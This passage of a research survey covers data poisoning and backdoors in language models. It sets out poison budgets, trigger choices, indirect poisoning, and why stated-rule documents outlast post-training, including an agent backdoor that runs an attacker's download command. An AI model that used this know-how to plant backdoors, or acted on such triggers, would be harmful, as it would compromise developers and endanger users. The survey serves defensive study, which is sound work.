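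They also poisoned copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of training, using the same learning rate for each, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. The copies had seen very different amounts of clean text, but all had a high attack success rate after four fully poisoned batches. Each batch contains 1,024 sequences, so four batches contain about 4,100 poisoned sequences. This is far more than 250, and the next experiment suggests a reason.

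Each training step updates a model's parameters once, using the average gradient over a batch of sequences. Souly and colleagues poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the sequences in some batches, and inserted these batches at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The frequency of poisoned batches had little effect on how many poisoned sequences the attack required to succeed, but it required more when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch.

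They hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include some poison. For example, 1,024 poisoned sequences would affect about ten updates if they made up 10% of each batch, but only two if they made up 50%. Adding more poison to a batch only increases its weight in that update. They leave testing this explanation to future work. Having too few poisoned updates would probably not be a problem for a real attacker, because a few hundred documents scattered through a whole pretraining run would mostly fall in different batches.

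Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues took models whose backdoor almost always made them switch language and trained them without poison for at least another 1,700 steps. How quickly the attack success rate fell depended on how the poison had been arranged, but they compared only three arrangements and did not draw a general rule. In another test, they trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches near the end of its training, followed by clean text. The decline was approximately logarithmic, meaning each doubling of the clean training removed about the same amount of the backdoor's effect.

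Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to strings that only resembled the trigger. This mostly stopped during the clean training, well before the backdoor disappeared. Poison early in a training run may therefore be harder to discover than poison near the end, if the backdoor lasts. Standard tests of ability would not reveal it, because none of the model's scores on eight benchmarks changed by more than one percentage point.

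### Fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests if they contained a trigger. The data consisted of poisoned examples, an equal number of harmful requests that the assistant refused, and a varying number of harmless questions and answers. Increasing the data set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

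They used a program to search for a simple formula that fitted the results. For β poisoned examples in a data set of n, it found

$$\text{attack success rate}=0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The number needed grows very slowly, approximately as log log n. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas could fit the same data, so this one summarises their results and may not hold for much larger data sets. They used the same method on Pythia and found no dependence on the amount of clean data.

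This harmful-request backdoor was easy to plant in Llama, but Zhang and colleagues could not plant a similar one in pretraining with 100 million tokens. Llama could already answer questions coherently, so it only had to learn when to stop refusing. This difference supports their revised explanation that the models in the pretraining experiment were not capable of the behaviour.

Souly and colleagues also planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether they used 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples. The learning rate had a much greater effect than the amount of training data. Lowering it to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

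The order of the data also mattered. When all of Llama's poisoned examples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards removed the backdoor almost entirely. When they came last, 100 or more worked well if the learning rate stayed constant, but they had little effect if it fell towards zero during training, as it often does in practice. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour under one set of training conditions, even if the required number stays nearly constant as the clean data grow.

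### Comparing the poison budgets

Hu and colleagues used a similar amount of poison for a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent runs the attacker's command. The table compares the budgets in tokens:

| Experiment | Poison tokens | Share of the corpus | Target behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 million | 0.001% | Gibberish | Clearly effective after post-training |
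| Zhang and colleagues | 100,000 | 0.0001% | Gibberish | Not clearly effective |
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | 420,000 | 0.0035% to 0.00016% | Gibberish | Effective at all four sizes, before post-training |
| Souly and colleagues, 100 documents | 168,000 | 0.0014% to 0.00006% | Gibberish | Ineffective at all four sizes |
| Hu and colleagues, 2,500 documents | 500,000 | 0.0005% | Running a specific command | Effective on 1.4% of prompts after post-training |

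The two gibberish experiments agree reasonably well. The first suggests that the attack starts to work between 100,000 and one million tokens, and the second narrows this to between 168,000 and 420,000. The agreement is only approximate because the first experiment used a different form of poison and measured the models after post-training.

The agent experiment used slightly more poison than the successful 250-document attack, but its trigger seldom worked. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the experiments differ in too many ways:

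| | Gibberish backdoor | Agent backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What the model must produce | Any random text | One specific command |
| Time of the test | At the end of pretraining | After fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning |
| Measure | Average rise in perplexity | Share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts |
| Average length of a poisoned document | 1,680 tokens | About 200 tokens |
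| Content of the poison | The trigger followed by gibberish | Ordinary prose that links the trigger to the command |
| Position of the trigger in the test | At the end of a text | In material attached to an unrelated request |
| Models | Four sizes, three runs each | One 4-billion-parameter model, one run |

If every attempt had the same chance of success, the 1.4% would mean a chance of about 0.04% per attempt, or one in 2,300. The trigger still made a difference, because the model never produced the command on the same tasks without it.

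The low figures are also imprecise. When Hu and colleagues used 20 times as much poison, at a rate of 0.01%, the trigger worked on 0.8% of prompts. They tested about 1,000 prompts, so the trigger worked roughly 14 times with the smaller amount of poison and eight times with the larger, a difference that could easily be chance. At 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, it worked on 20% of prompts. This suggests that the agent backdoor needs far more poison than the gibberish backdoor to work often.

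But the agent experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the corpus matters, because the corpus always contained 100 billion tokens. If a reliable agent backdoor needs 100 million poisoned tokens in that corpus, it might need the same number in a corpus ten times larger, or it might need a billion. Of these three sets of pretraining experiments, only the one by Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text separately from the amount of poison. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, and says it is unclear whether it holds for larger models or for behaviours such as writing insecure code.

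### How poison affects overall quality

A separate question is how much a given share of poison harms a model's predictions on clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, investigated this by training language models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters. For each poison rate ε, they trained a poisoned model and a clean one of the same design, for the same time, and calculated

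$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}}-1$$

on clean text. If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 20.4, Δ is 0.02, or 2%. The poison consisted of chats in which a trigger preceded either random text or a French translation. It therefore resembled the poison used for backdoors, but the rates were higher, and the researchers did not measure whether the trigger worked.

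They found that the harm, Δ, approximately followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poison rate and the exponent a determines how quickly the harm grows. Doubling the poison rate doubles the harm if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2. In these models, a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. This is unexpected because a standard mathematical argument predicts that a is exactly 2.

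The argument is easiest to follow in a model with one parameter, θ. Suppose the loss on clean data is θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0, and the loss on poison is (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 1. Training on a mixture minimises

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\theta^2}{2}+\varepsilon\,\frac{(\theta-1)^2}{2}$$

and the minimum is at θ = ε. The parameter moves in proportion to the poison, but the clean loss rises by only ε²/2. At 1% poison the rise is 0.00005, and at 2% it is 0.0002, or four times as much. Near its lowest point, the clean loss is almost flat, so a small movement costs very little.

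Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for a model with any number of parameters if the losses are smooth and training on clean data ends at a proper minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. To a close approximation, the parameters shift by −εH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the poison's loss at the clean solution and H is the Hessian of the clean loss. The increase in the loss on clean test data is then approximately

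$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,g^{\top}H^{-1}\,G\,H^{-1}g$$

where G is the Hessian of the test loss. For small changes, this is also the relative increase in perplexity. More generally, a smooth loss permits only whole-number powers of ε, so a truly fractional exponent means that one of the proof's assumptions must fail.

### Heavy-tailed data

Halder and colleagues show that a fractional exponent can arise when the data are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A learner estimating an average can limit the effect of poison by reducing every value above a cut-off τ to τ. A higher cut-off preserves more of the genuine extreme values but lets each poisoned value move the average further, so the best cut-off depends on how much poison there is.

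If the chance that a clean value exceeds u falls as u⁻², the total error is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\tau}+\varepsilon\tau$$

where the first term comes from the lost extreme values and the second from the poison. With 1% poison, the best cut-off is 10. Each term is then 0.1, their sum is 0.2, and the squared error is 0.04. With 4% poison, the best cut-off is 5, the sum is 0.4, and the squared error is 0.16. Four times the poison causes four times the harm, so the exponent is 1. In the smooth model, it would cause 16 times the harm.

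If the chance falls as u to the power −q, the exponent is 2 − 2/q, which is 4/3 when q is 3 and approaches 2 as extreme values become rarer. The proof for smooth models doesn't apply here, because the best cut-off grows without limit as the poison rate approaches zero. A cut-off alone would not produce this result, because with few extreme values it would discard almost nothing important.

Language models don't normally have an explicit cut-off of this kind. Halder and colleagues propose that the limited length of training has the same effect. They approximate the loss near the end of training by a bowl that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. After a training time T, the model has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−λT) of the distance to the minimum in a direction with curvature λ. With T = 10, it has covered more than 99.9% where the curvature is 1, but only about 10% where it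 is 0.01. Stopping then leaves the flattest directions mostly unlearned, much as a cut-off discards the most extreme values.

The proofs cover the smooth case, the effect of a cut-off that adapts to the poison, and a simplified regression model. Simulations of the regression model gave the predicted exponents. The application to language models is a hypothesis. It requires the bowl-shaped approximation to hold and nearly flat directions to be common enough to form a heavy tail. Halder and colleagues found signs of such a tail in one model with 168 million parameters. They also assume that training happens to last about as long as the effects of the cut-off and the poison take to balance, and they have no independent way to set or measure that time.

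Some of the results may have a simpler explanation. Real training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and the clean test data may differ slightly from the training data. In either case, the clean test loss isn't flat where training ends, so the harm includes a term proportional to ε as well as one proportional to ε². Over a limited range of poison rates, their sum can look like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2. Halder and colleagues include a linear term in their theory, but argue that it cannot explain the fractional exponents of their larger models.

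### Why backdoors and general damage depend on different quantities

The simplified regression model also helps explain when clean data dilute poison. It has many parameters, and each training example affects only one of them. If every parameter has plenty of clean examples, each also receives some poison, but the clean examples heavily outnumber it, and the parameter moves by only about ετ. The squared error is then about (ετ)², or 0.01 when ε is 1% and τ is 10. If each parameter has only a few clean examples, most parameters receive no poison, but a single poisoned example moves the parameter it affects by about τ. About 1% of the parameters then have a squared error of around τ² = 100, so the average squared error is around 1, or 100 times as much.

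Predictions about common words are like parameters with plenty of clean examples, because those examples outnumber the poison everywhere. The response to a rare trigger is like a parameter with hardly any clean examples, and a larger corpus doesn't add more, as in the earlier counting example. This analogy goes beyond what Halder and colleagues tested, since they measured only the average harm on clean data.

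As a corpus grows, a fixed number of poisoned documents should therefore do less general damage but still be able to plant a backdoor. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the largest corpus had 260 billion tokens and the smallest had 12 billion, so 250 poisoned documents made up a share almost 22 times smaller in the largest. Keeping the poison rate the same would have taken about 5,400 documents, but the backdoor still worked with 250. If general damage followed a power law at such low rates, it would have fallen by a factor of 22 with an exponent of 1, and by about 470 with an exponent of 2. This calculation is only an illustration, because Halder and colleagues caution that their power law may not extend to very small poison rates.

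Projects such as Poison Fountain would therefore have to produce more poison as developers collect more clean data, but an attacker planting a simple backdoor with a rare trigger apparently would not.

Belief manipulation probably falls between these cases. A well-known phone appears in a huge number of clean documents, which all influence what a model predicts after its name, but a few hundred poisoned pages might be most of the training text about an obscure product. The amount of clean text on the subject may therefore matter more than the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues can't settle this, because they tested belief manipulation only at a poison rate of 0.1% and with one corpus size.

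## Poison that hides its target behaviour, and whether it survives later training, 2025 to 2026

Most poison contains the behaviour the attacker wants, so a developer who notices the behaviour can search the corpus for it. Even the code attacks that leave out the insecure word include the rest of the insecure line. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response when neither was in the training data. They call this indirect data poisoning.

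This poison was designed to help publishers find out who has used their data. A publisher adds it to a dataset before releasing it, waits for a company to train a model, and then gives the model a secret prompt. Planting the secret prompt and response directly in the dataset could fail if the company stops its model from repeating training text word for word. Poison that never contains the secret gets around that defence.

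### Finding text that teaches something else

The secret prompt is 256 random tokens, and the response is one, five or ten more. The publisher first needs a surrogate trained on clean text. The gradient of the surrogate's loss on the secret response shows how its parameters would move if it trained on the secret. The publisher then looks for n other sequences whose combined gradient points the same way:

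$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\;\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{secret}},\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta L(x_i)\Big)$$

L_secret is the loss on the response given the prompt, and L(xᵢ) is the ordinary next-token loss on a poisoned sequence. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Wallace and colleagues used a similar principle in 2020, but replaced tokens one at a time. Bouaziz and colleagues make the choice continuous during optimisation. For each position, their program stores a probability for every token in the vocabulary and feeds the surrogate a weighted average of the tokens' embeddings. Small changes in the probabilities then produce small changes in the gradient, so the program can improve all positions together. After 200 rounds, it draws one token for each position.

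The resulting text is a jumble of words and punctuation. According to the paper, the poison shares no run of tokens with the secret, but the published sample appears to repeat runs of two or three of the response's five tokens. The full response never appears, so a search for it would find nothing.

Bouaziz and colleagues tested the poison by training models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. They used 5 billion tokens for the two smaller sizes and 10 billion for the largest. They made 64 poisoned sequences for each secret and inserted them repeatedly at random positions, usually until they made up 0.003% of the corpus. A response token counted as learned if it was among the model's 20 most likely predictions. With five-token responses, the models learned 20%, 80% and 100% of the tokens, from smallest to largest. Size may not be the only reason for the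 difference, because the largest model was trained on twice as much text and therefore twice as much poison. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

In another test, they kept the amount of poison fixed and increased the corpus from 5 to 10 and then 20 billion tokens. The 360-million-parameter model learned 25%, 25% and 20% of the response, respectively. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the corpus. But in the earlier test, a model of the same size learned 80% at the same starting rate, so the attack's strength seems to vary greatly between secrets or training runs.

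### Proving that a model trained on a dataset

A publisher who accuses a company needs to know how often an innocent model would pass the test by luck. If the publisher draws each response token at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, the chance that it is among an innocent model's ℓ most likely predictions is ℓ/V. For n response tokens, the chance of at least k matches is

$$P(\text{at least }k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\Big(\frac{\ell}{V}\Big)^{j}\Big(1-\frac{\ell}{V}\Big)^{n-j}$$

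The vocabulary in these experiments had 49,136 tokens. With ℓ at 20, a token matches by chance about once in 2,457 tries. The probability of one match out of five is 0.2%, and the probability of five out of five is about 10⁻¹⁷. The calculation needs no assumptions about how the company trained its model, because the randomness comes from the publisher's choice of response. It does assume that the publisher fixed the secrets in advance, rather than trying many and reporting only the best.

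For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, four secrets with five-token responses gave a false-detection probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵. The test needs only the model's top predictions, which some commercial services provide. The best competing method, which needs all the model's probabilities, gave a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The poison also worked when the surrogate and the victim had different sizes. For a victim with 135 million parameters, poison made with surrogates of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters gave probabilities of 8 × 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that larger surrogates make better poison. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the formula gives these probabilities for one, two and three matches out of four, with ℓ at 10. When the victim used a different tokenizer, it still learned 59% of the response on average. However, the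 bound no longer strictly applied, because the response was no longer a random sequence of the victim's tokens.

A positive result shows that the model trained on the poison, but not necessarily on the publisher's dataset. In one test, Bouaziz and colleagues put the poison in a different dataset of the same kind, and the models learned the secret equally well. Anyone who copied the poison into another corpus could therefore make a company that trained on that corpus appear to have used the publisher's dataset when it hadn't.

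The secret also survived further training on a billion clean tokens. This training was still next-token prediction on text from the same sources as the original corpus, so it provides little evidence about whether the secret would survive conversion into an assistant. The experiments also do not show whether indirect poison could teach a model anything harmful. Reproducing a few random tokens after a long random prompt is useful as a watermark but would be of little use to an attacker. A standard quality classifier also rated all the poison as low quality.

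### When clean data strengthen the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found indirect poison that works only when the training set also contains clean data. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers in prompts that contained a certain first name. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, from prompts with other names or no name, it answered in German to 72% of prompts with the chosen name and to none of the others.

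Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the effect. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation using a simple regression. In the poison, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always appear together, so the data don't show which one goes with German. If the task is twice as strong an input as the trigger, their weights a and b must satisfy 2a + b = 1 to produce the full effect. A regression that favours small weights gives a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, so the trigger without the task produces only 0.2 of the effect. Clean lists contain the task without the trigger or German, which adds the condition 2a = 0. The weights are then a = 0 and b = 1, so the trigger alone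 produces the full effect.

The number lists carry the trait only if the model that wrote them and the victim model start from the same parameters. An attacker could meet this condition when somebody fine-tunes a public model, but not when a company pretrains its own. Clarke and colleagues ran a second experiment without this requirement, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on obsolete names for birds, with the trigger in each request. When they added modern bird names without the trigger, the share of triggered answers written as if in the 19th century rose from 8.1% to 71.9%. A developer who tested a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could miss both backdoors.

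### Describing a behaviour instead of demonstrating it

Poison can also describe a behaviour instead of showing it. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested whether GPT-3 would behave like a chatbot it had only read about. After fine-tuning on many paraphrases of the descriptions, the largest version did the described task correctly 17% of the time, compared with about 2% without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning without paraphrases gave no improvement. Even the smallest models could recall the descriptions, but larger ones were better at acting on them.

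*Tell, don't show* (2023) found that descriptions influenced models less than demonstrations did, with no clear trend as models grew. Later work with larger models found stronger effects. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of fictional chatbots, with no examples of their conversations. When they then trained it step by step to behave like one of those chatbots, it adopted the behaviour more fully than it did without the descriptions.

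Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model then used the false temperature when asked to write software for an oven, and it continued to assert most kinds of claim when another model argued against them. Varied documents worked better than paraphrases of one text. Claims that contradicted basic science were easier to undo.

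In October 2026, Hu and colleagues applied this approach to pretraining. They wanted a command-line agent to run a command that downloads and executes a program from the attacker's server whenever a trigger appeared. They compared two kinds of poison. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Stated rules were ordinary technical documents, such as a note about a software change, which mentioned that the trigger calls for the command. These documents contain the command, so they aren't strictly indirect poisoning, but none of them shows an agent running it.

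Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both kinds of document. It first listed broad areas of computing and specific topics within each, then wrote documents that combined a topic with a style, such as a manual page or a forum answer. The text around the trigger and the command varied, but the link between them stayed the same, to encourage the model trained on them to learn that link and not the surrounding text.

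There were also two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was an ordinary string, any file path containing a particular company's name, which the company's employees might type themselves.

### What survived post-training

Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% was poison. For the stated rules, that was about 500,000 documents. They then turned each model into an agent using clean data, with supervised fine-tuning on commands and general questions, preference training on safe answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They trained each poisoned model three times. The table gives the average share of about 1,000 test prompts on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts,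 with the range over the three runs in brackets:

| Trigger and poison | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, stated rules | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) |
| Rare string, stated rules | 2.1% (0–3.6%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |
| Ordinary string, demonstrations | 0% | 0.3% (0–0.9%) | 3.2% (1.4–5.9%) |
| Rare string, demonstrations | 0% | 0% | 0% |

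Stated rules worked far better than demonstrations, and larger models were more vulnerable on average. The ordinary-string backdoor worked equally well on file paths absent from the poison. Clean models never produced the command, and poisoned models did as well as them on ordinary tasks.

Post-training made the backdoor more visible. For the 4-billion-parameter model with stated rules and the ordinary string, the average was 30.2% after pretraining, with one run at 1.3% and another at 85.0%. The average rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and then barely changed. Before fine-tuning, the model hadn't learned the conversation format used in the test. Fine-tuning taught it to produce commands in response to requests, and it then applied what it had learned about the trigger in pretraining.

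Hu and colleagues think demonstrations teach a habit of replying in a certain way, which clean conversations overwrite, while stated rules teach something closer to a fact, which clean conversations don't contradict. The experiment doesn't isolate this difference, because the stated rules came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20, and the results of Slocum and colleagues suggest that variety itself matters.

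The two triggers also appeared in different kinds of request. The ordinary string was in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is a plausible answer. The rare string was in notes attached to unrelated tasks, and Hu and colleagues had removed any task that involved downloading or installing. This difference probably explains some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. The reported controls don't include setup requests that name a different company, so it isn't clear how closely the backdoor depends on the name.

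### One success in 32 attempts

If every attempt has the same chance p of producing the command, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

If an agent has an 8% chance of running the command on each attempt, the chance that all 32 attempts fail is 0.92³², or about 7%, which leaves a 93% chance of at least one success. An agent that runs the command about once in every 12 attempts could therefore score 92.7%.

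With the ordinary string and stated rules, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command in 50.9% of single attempts, compared with 10.9% and 0.7% for the smaller models. With the rare string, the rates were 1.8%, 0.4% and 0.1% from largest to smallest. With demonstrations and the ordinary string, the largest model's rate was 0.1%.

These figures also show that the chance of success varies by prompt. The weakest of the three 4-billion-parameter runs produced the command in 37.2% of attempts. If that chance were the same for every prompt, practically every prompt would succeed at least once in 32 attempts, but only 96.7% did in the best run. Some prompts nearly always activate the backdoor and others rarely or never do, so an attacker may need only one attempt with a vulnerable prompt and may gain nothing from repeated attempts with a resistant one.

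A few additional runs used less poison and gave each model a different amount of clean text. With 250 poisoned documents, the ordinary string never worked at any model size. With 50,000 poisoned documents for the rare string, the agent produced the command on 20.8% of prompts when the model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion tokens, but on only 0.8% when it had 4 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion. This contradicts the pattern in the main experiment and could mean that clean text dilutes this kind of poison. But each figure comes from one run, and results in the main experiment varied widely between runs.

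### A planted preference that faded

In July 2026, Graf and colleagues reported a trend in the opposite direction. They estimated how many web comments reach a training corpus and tested how such comments affect a model. For the test, they wrote questions and answers that favoured one brand over a competitor. The three comparisons, taken from Zhang and colleagues, were between two car makers, two aircraft makers and two vaccine makers. For each, they used 40 question-answer pairs as poison and kept 20 for testing.

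They pretrained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations and safety data. They tested the models as Zhang and colleagues had, by comparing the probabilities of two answers that differed only in which brand they favoured. Clean models favoured the attacker's brand 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points poisoning added, for poison in the form of a conversation between a user and an assistant:

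| Parameters | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +11.2 | +2.3 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the effect before fine-tuning was about the same in models of every size. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept 40% of the effect and the largest kept 14%. At 0.001%, larger models learned the preference more strongly in pretraining, but the effect left after fine-tuning did not consistently rise or fall with size. The evidence that larger models lose more of the effect therefore comes mainly from the heavily poisoned runs. The remaining effects in the two largest models are also small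 for a test with 20 questions per comparison.

Removing the conversation labels did not make the preference last longer. Poison consisting of just a question followed by an answer raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score by 18.2 points before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning the score was 0.3 points below the clean model's. This is consistent with the agent experiment's result for ordinary prose, because the text here still demonstrated an answer rather than stating a rule.

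### Which differences could explain the conflict

The two experiments both ask whether poison in pretraining survives clean post-training, but they have little else in common:

| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | One fixed command after a trigger | Preference for a brand, with no trigger |
| Measure | Whether the agent writes the command | Which of two prepared answers is more probable |
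| Parameters | 0.6 to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Pretraining text | 100 billion tokens for every size | About 2.6 to 52 billion tokens, growing with size |
| Poison at 0.1% | 100 million tokens for every size | About 2.6 to 52 million tokens |
| Variety | About 500,000 documents for the stated rules | 40 question-answer pairs per comparison |
| Clean post-training | Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning only |

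The model sizes overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, so both trends could be correct within their own ranges. The amount of training data probably does not explain why the preference faded. Larger models in the brand experiment were trained on more poison in total, which should have helped the preference survive, although their training data also included more clean text about the same brands.

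Whether the poison uses a trigger seems to matter more, because clean text can counteract a planted opinion about a car maker but has little effect on behaviour tied to a rare trigger. Fine-tuning on conversations may also teach a model to compare brands more evenly, and a larger model might learn this better. The agent's fine-tuning, in contrast, taught it to write commands, which is the skill the backdoor relies on. Still, planted preferences survived post-training in experiments by Zhang and colleagues on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear effect of size.

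Repetition may also have made the brand preference fragile. If each pair is about 50 tokens long, the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on each of its 40 pairs roughly 26,000 times at the highest poison rate. It could have learned the wording of those answers without learning a general preference for the brand. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also used only 40 training questions per comparison.

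The measured effect of poisoning also depends on the test. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about capital cities. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. They then had the models answer yes-or-no questions in a game where a fixed program used the answers to choose a city. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

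The apparent effect of model size can depend on the measure. In three models of one family, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the direct preference was always at least 97%, but the effect on the game fell from 14.4 points to 4.0 and then 3.1 as size increased. Checking only which of two answers ranks first can also hide an effect. With less poison, some facts passed the direct test because the true capital still ranked first, although its lead had almost disappeared. Graf and colleagues' models might likewise have kept a weaker preference that no longer changed which answer ranked first. Allowing 32 attempts cannot explain the upward trend in the agent experiment, since the single-attempt rates also rose with size.

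To test why some planted behaviours fade, researchers could plant the same brand preference either for all users or only after a rare trigger, in models of the same sizes with the same clean data and post-training. If only the triggered preference survived, competition from clean text would be the likely reason the other faded. If both faded, the cause would more likely be the kind of behaviour or the post-training. The researchers would need to test each version with 40 repeated texts and with many thousands of different ones, and measure both the probabilities the models assign to prepared answers and what the models write.

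A well-funded laboratory could afford this experiment. The training times reported by Hu and colleagues suggest that pretraining one model of each of their three sizes takes about 2,900 processor-hours. Testing four kinds of poison with three runs each would take about 34,000. Developers could test whether the trend continues in much larger models by planting harmless poison in models they are training anyway. Swiss developers did this with *Apertus* (2025), an open family of language models. They added 50 documents for each of several false facts about Pokémon, written as fan pages, conversations and dense paragraphs of statements. They also added 50 conversations, each included twice, to teach the model to reply in German after a trigger.

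## Finding and limiting poison when there are no labels to check, 2021 to 2026

The developers of Apertus know what they planted and can test for it. Other developers don't know whether their corpus contains poison, let alone what the trigger is. With a classifier, they could look first for labels that don't match their inputs, as Tsipras and colleagues did when they ranked images by loss. A high next-token loss is much weaker evidence of poison, because names, numbers and changes of subject are hard to predict in clean text too, and no reviewer can say what the next word should have been. Defenders have to rely on how a text reads, what training on it would do to a model, or how the finished model behaves.

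### Perplexity, distance and early stopping

Wallace and colleagues tested three defences against their own poison, which never contains its trigger. They ran the tests on their sentiment classifier, with 50 poisoned sentences, but not on their language model.

The optimised sentences often aren't fluent English, so a language model should predict them poorly. Wallace and colleagues ranked 6,970 training sentences by their perplexity under GPT-2 and counted how far down the list an inspector would have to read to find the poison. The top 622 sentences, about 9% of the data, contained 18 of the 50 poisoned ones. A random 9% would have contained four or five, so the ranking helped, but the inspector would still have read about 34 clean sentences for every poisoned one, because many genuine film reviews are just as convoluted as the poison.

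A defender who has noticed the misbehaviour and worked out the trigger can do better. Wallace and colleagues took the test sentences that the poisoned classifier got wrong and used a language model's internal representations to measure how close each training sentence was to the nearest of them. They had to inspect 1,555 sentences, or 22% of the data, to find 42 of the 50 poisoned sentences this way.

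Early stopping requires no knowledge of the attack. As training went on, the attack's success rose slowly, while accuracy on clean sentences rose quickly and then levelled off. A developer who stops sooner than usual therefore gets a less poisoned model but loses some accuracy. However, a developer who doesn't know about the attack can't measure its success, and so can't tell when to stop. The defence also depends on the model reading the same examples repeatedly. In pretraining, a model reads most documents only once or a few times, so stopping halfway would skip half of the clean text along with half of the poison, and an attacker could compensate by posting twice as much poison.

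### Which poison a perplexity filter can catch

Perplexity works far better against gibberish. Suppose a document has 400 tokens of ordinary prose, with an average loss of 3, followed by 400 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, with an average loss of about 10.8. The overall average is 6.9, which gives a perplexity of about 990, compared with 20 for the prose alone. The attacker can't make random tokens more predictable without making them less random, but can hide them in a longer document. With 4,000 tokens of prose before the same gibberish, the perplexity is only about 41, so a filter has to score short passages as well as whole documents.

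Such a filter has much less to detect when the poison is fluent. Brand recommendations, the stated rules of Hu and colleagues, and sentences that a language model writes around a trigger all read like ordinary prose. A trigger can also be a style of writing, so no single word stands out. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ONION, a 2021 defence that deletes words that make a prompt unusually hard to predict, against a trigger of this kind. They fine-tuned a model on four question-and-answer datasets, with a backdoor that responded to questions written in the style of the Bible. ONION left the attack success rate above 92% on all four.

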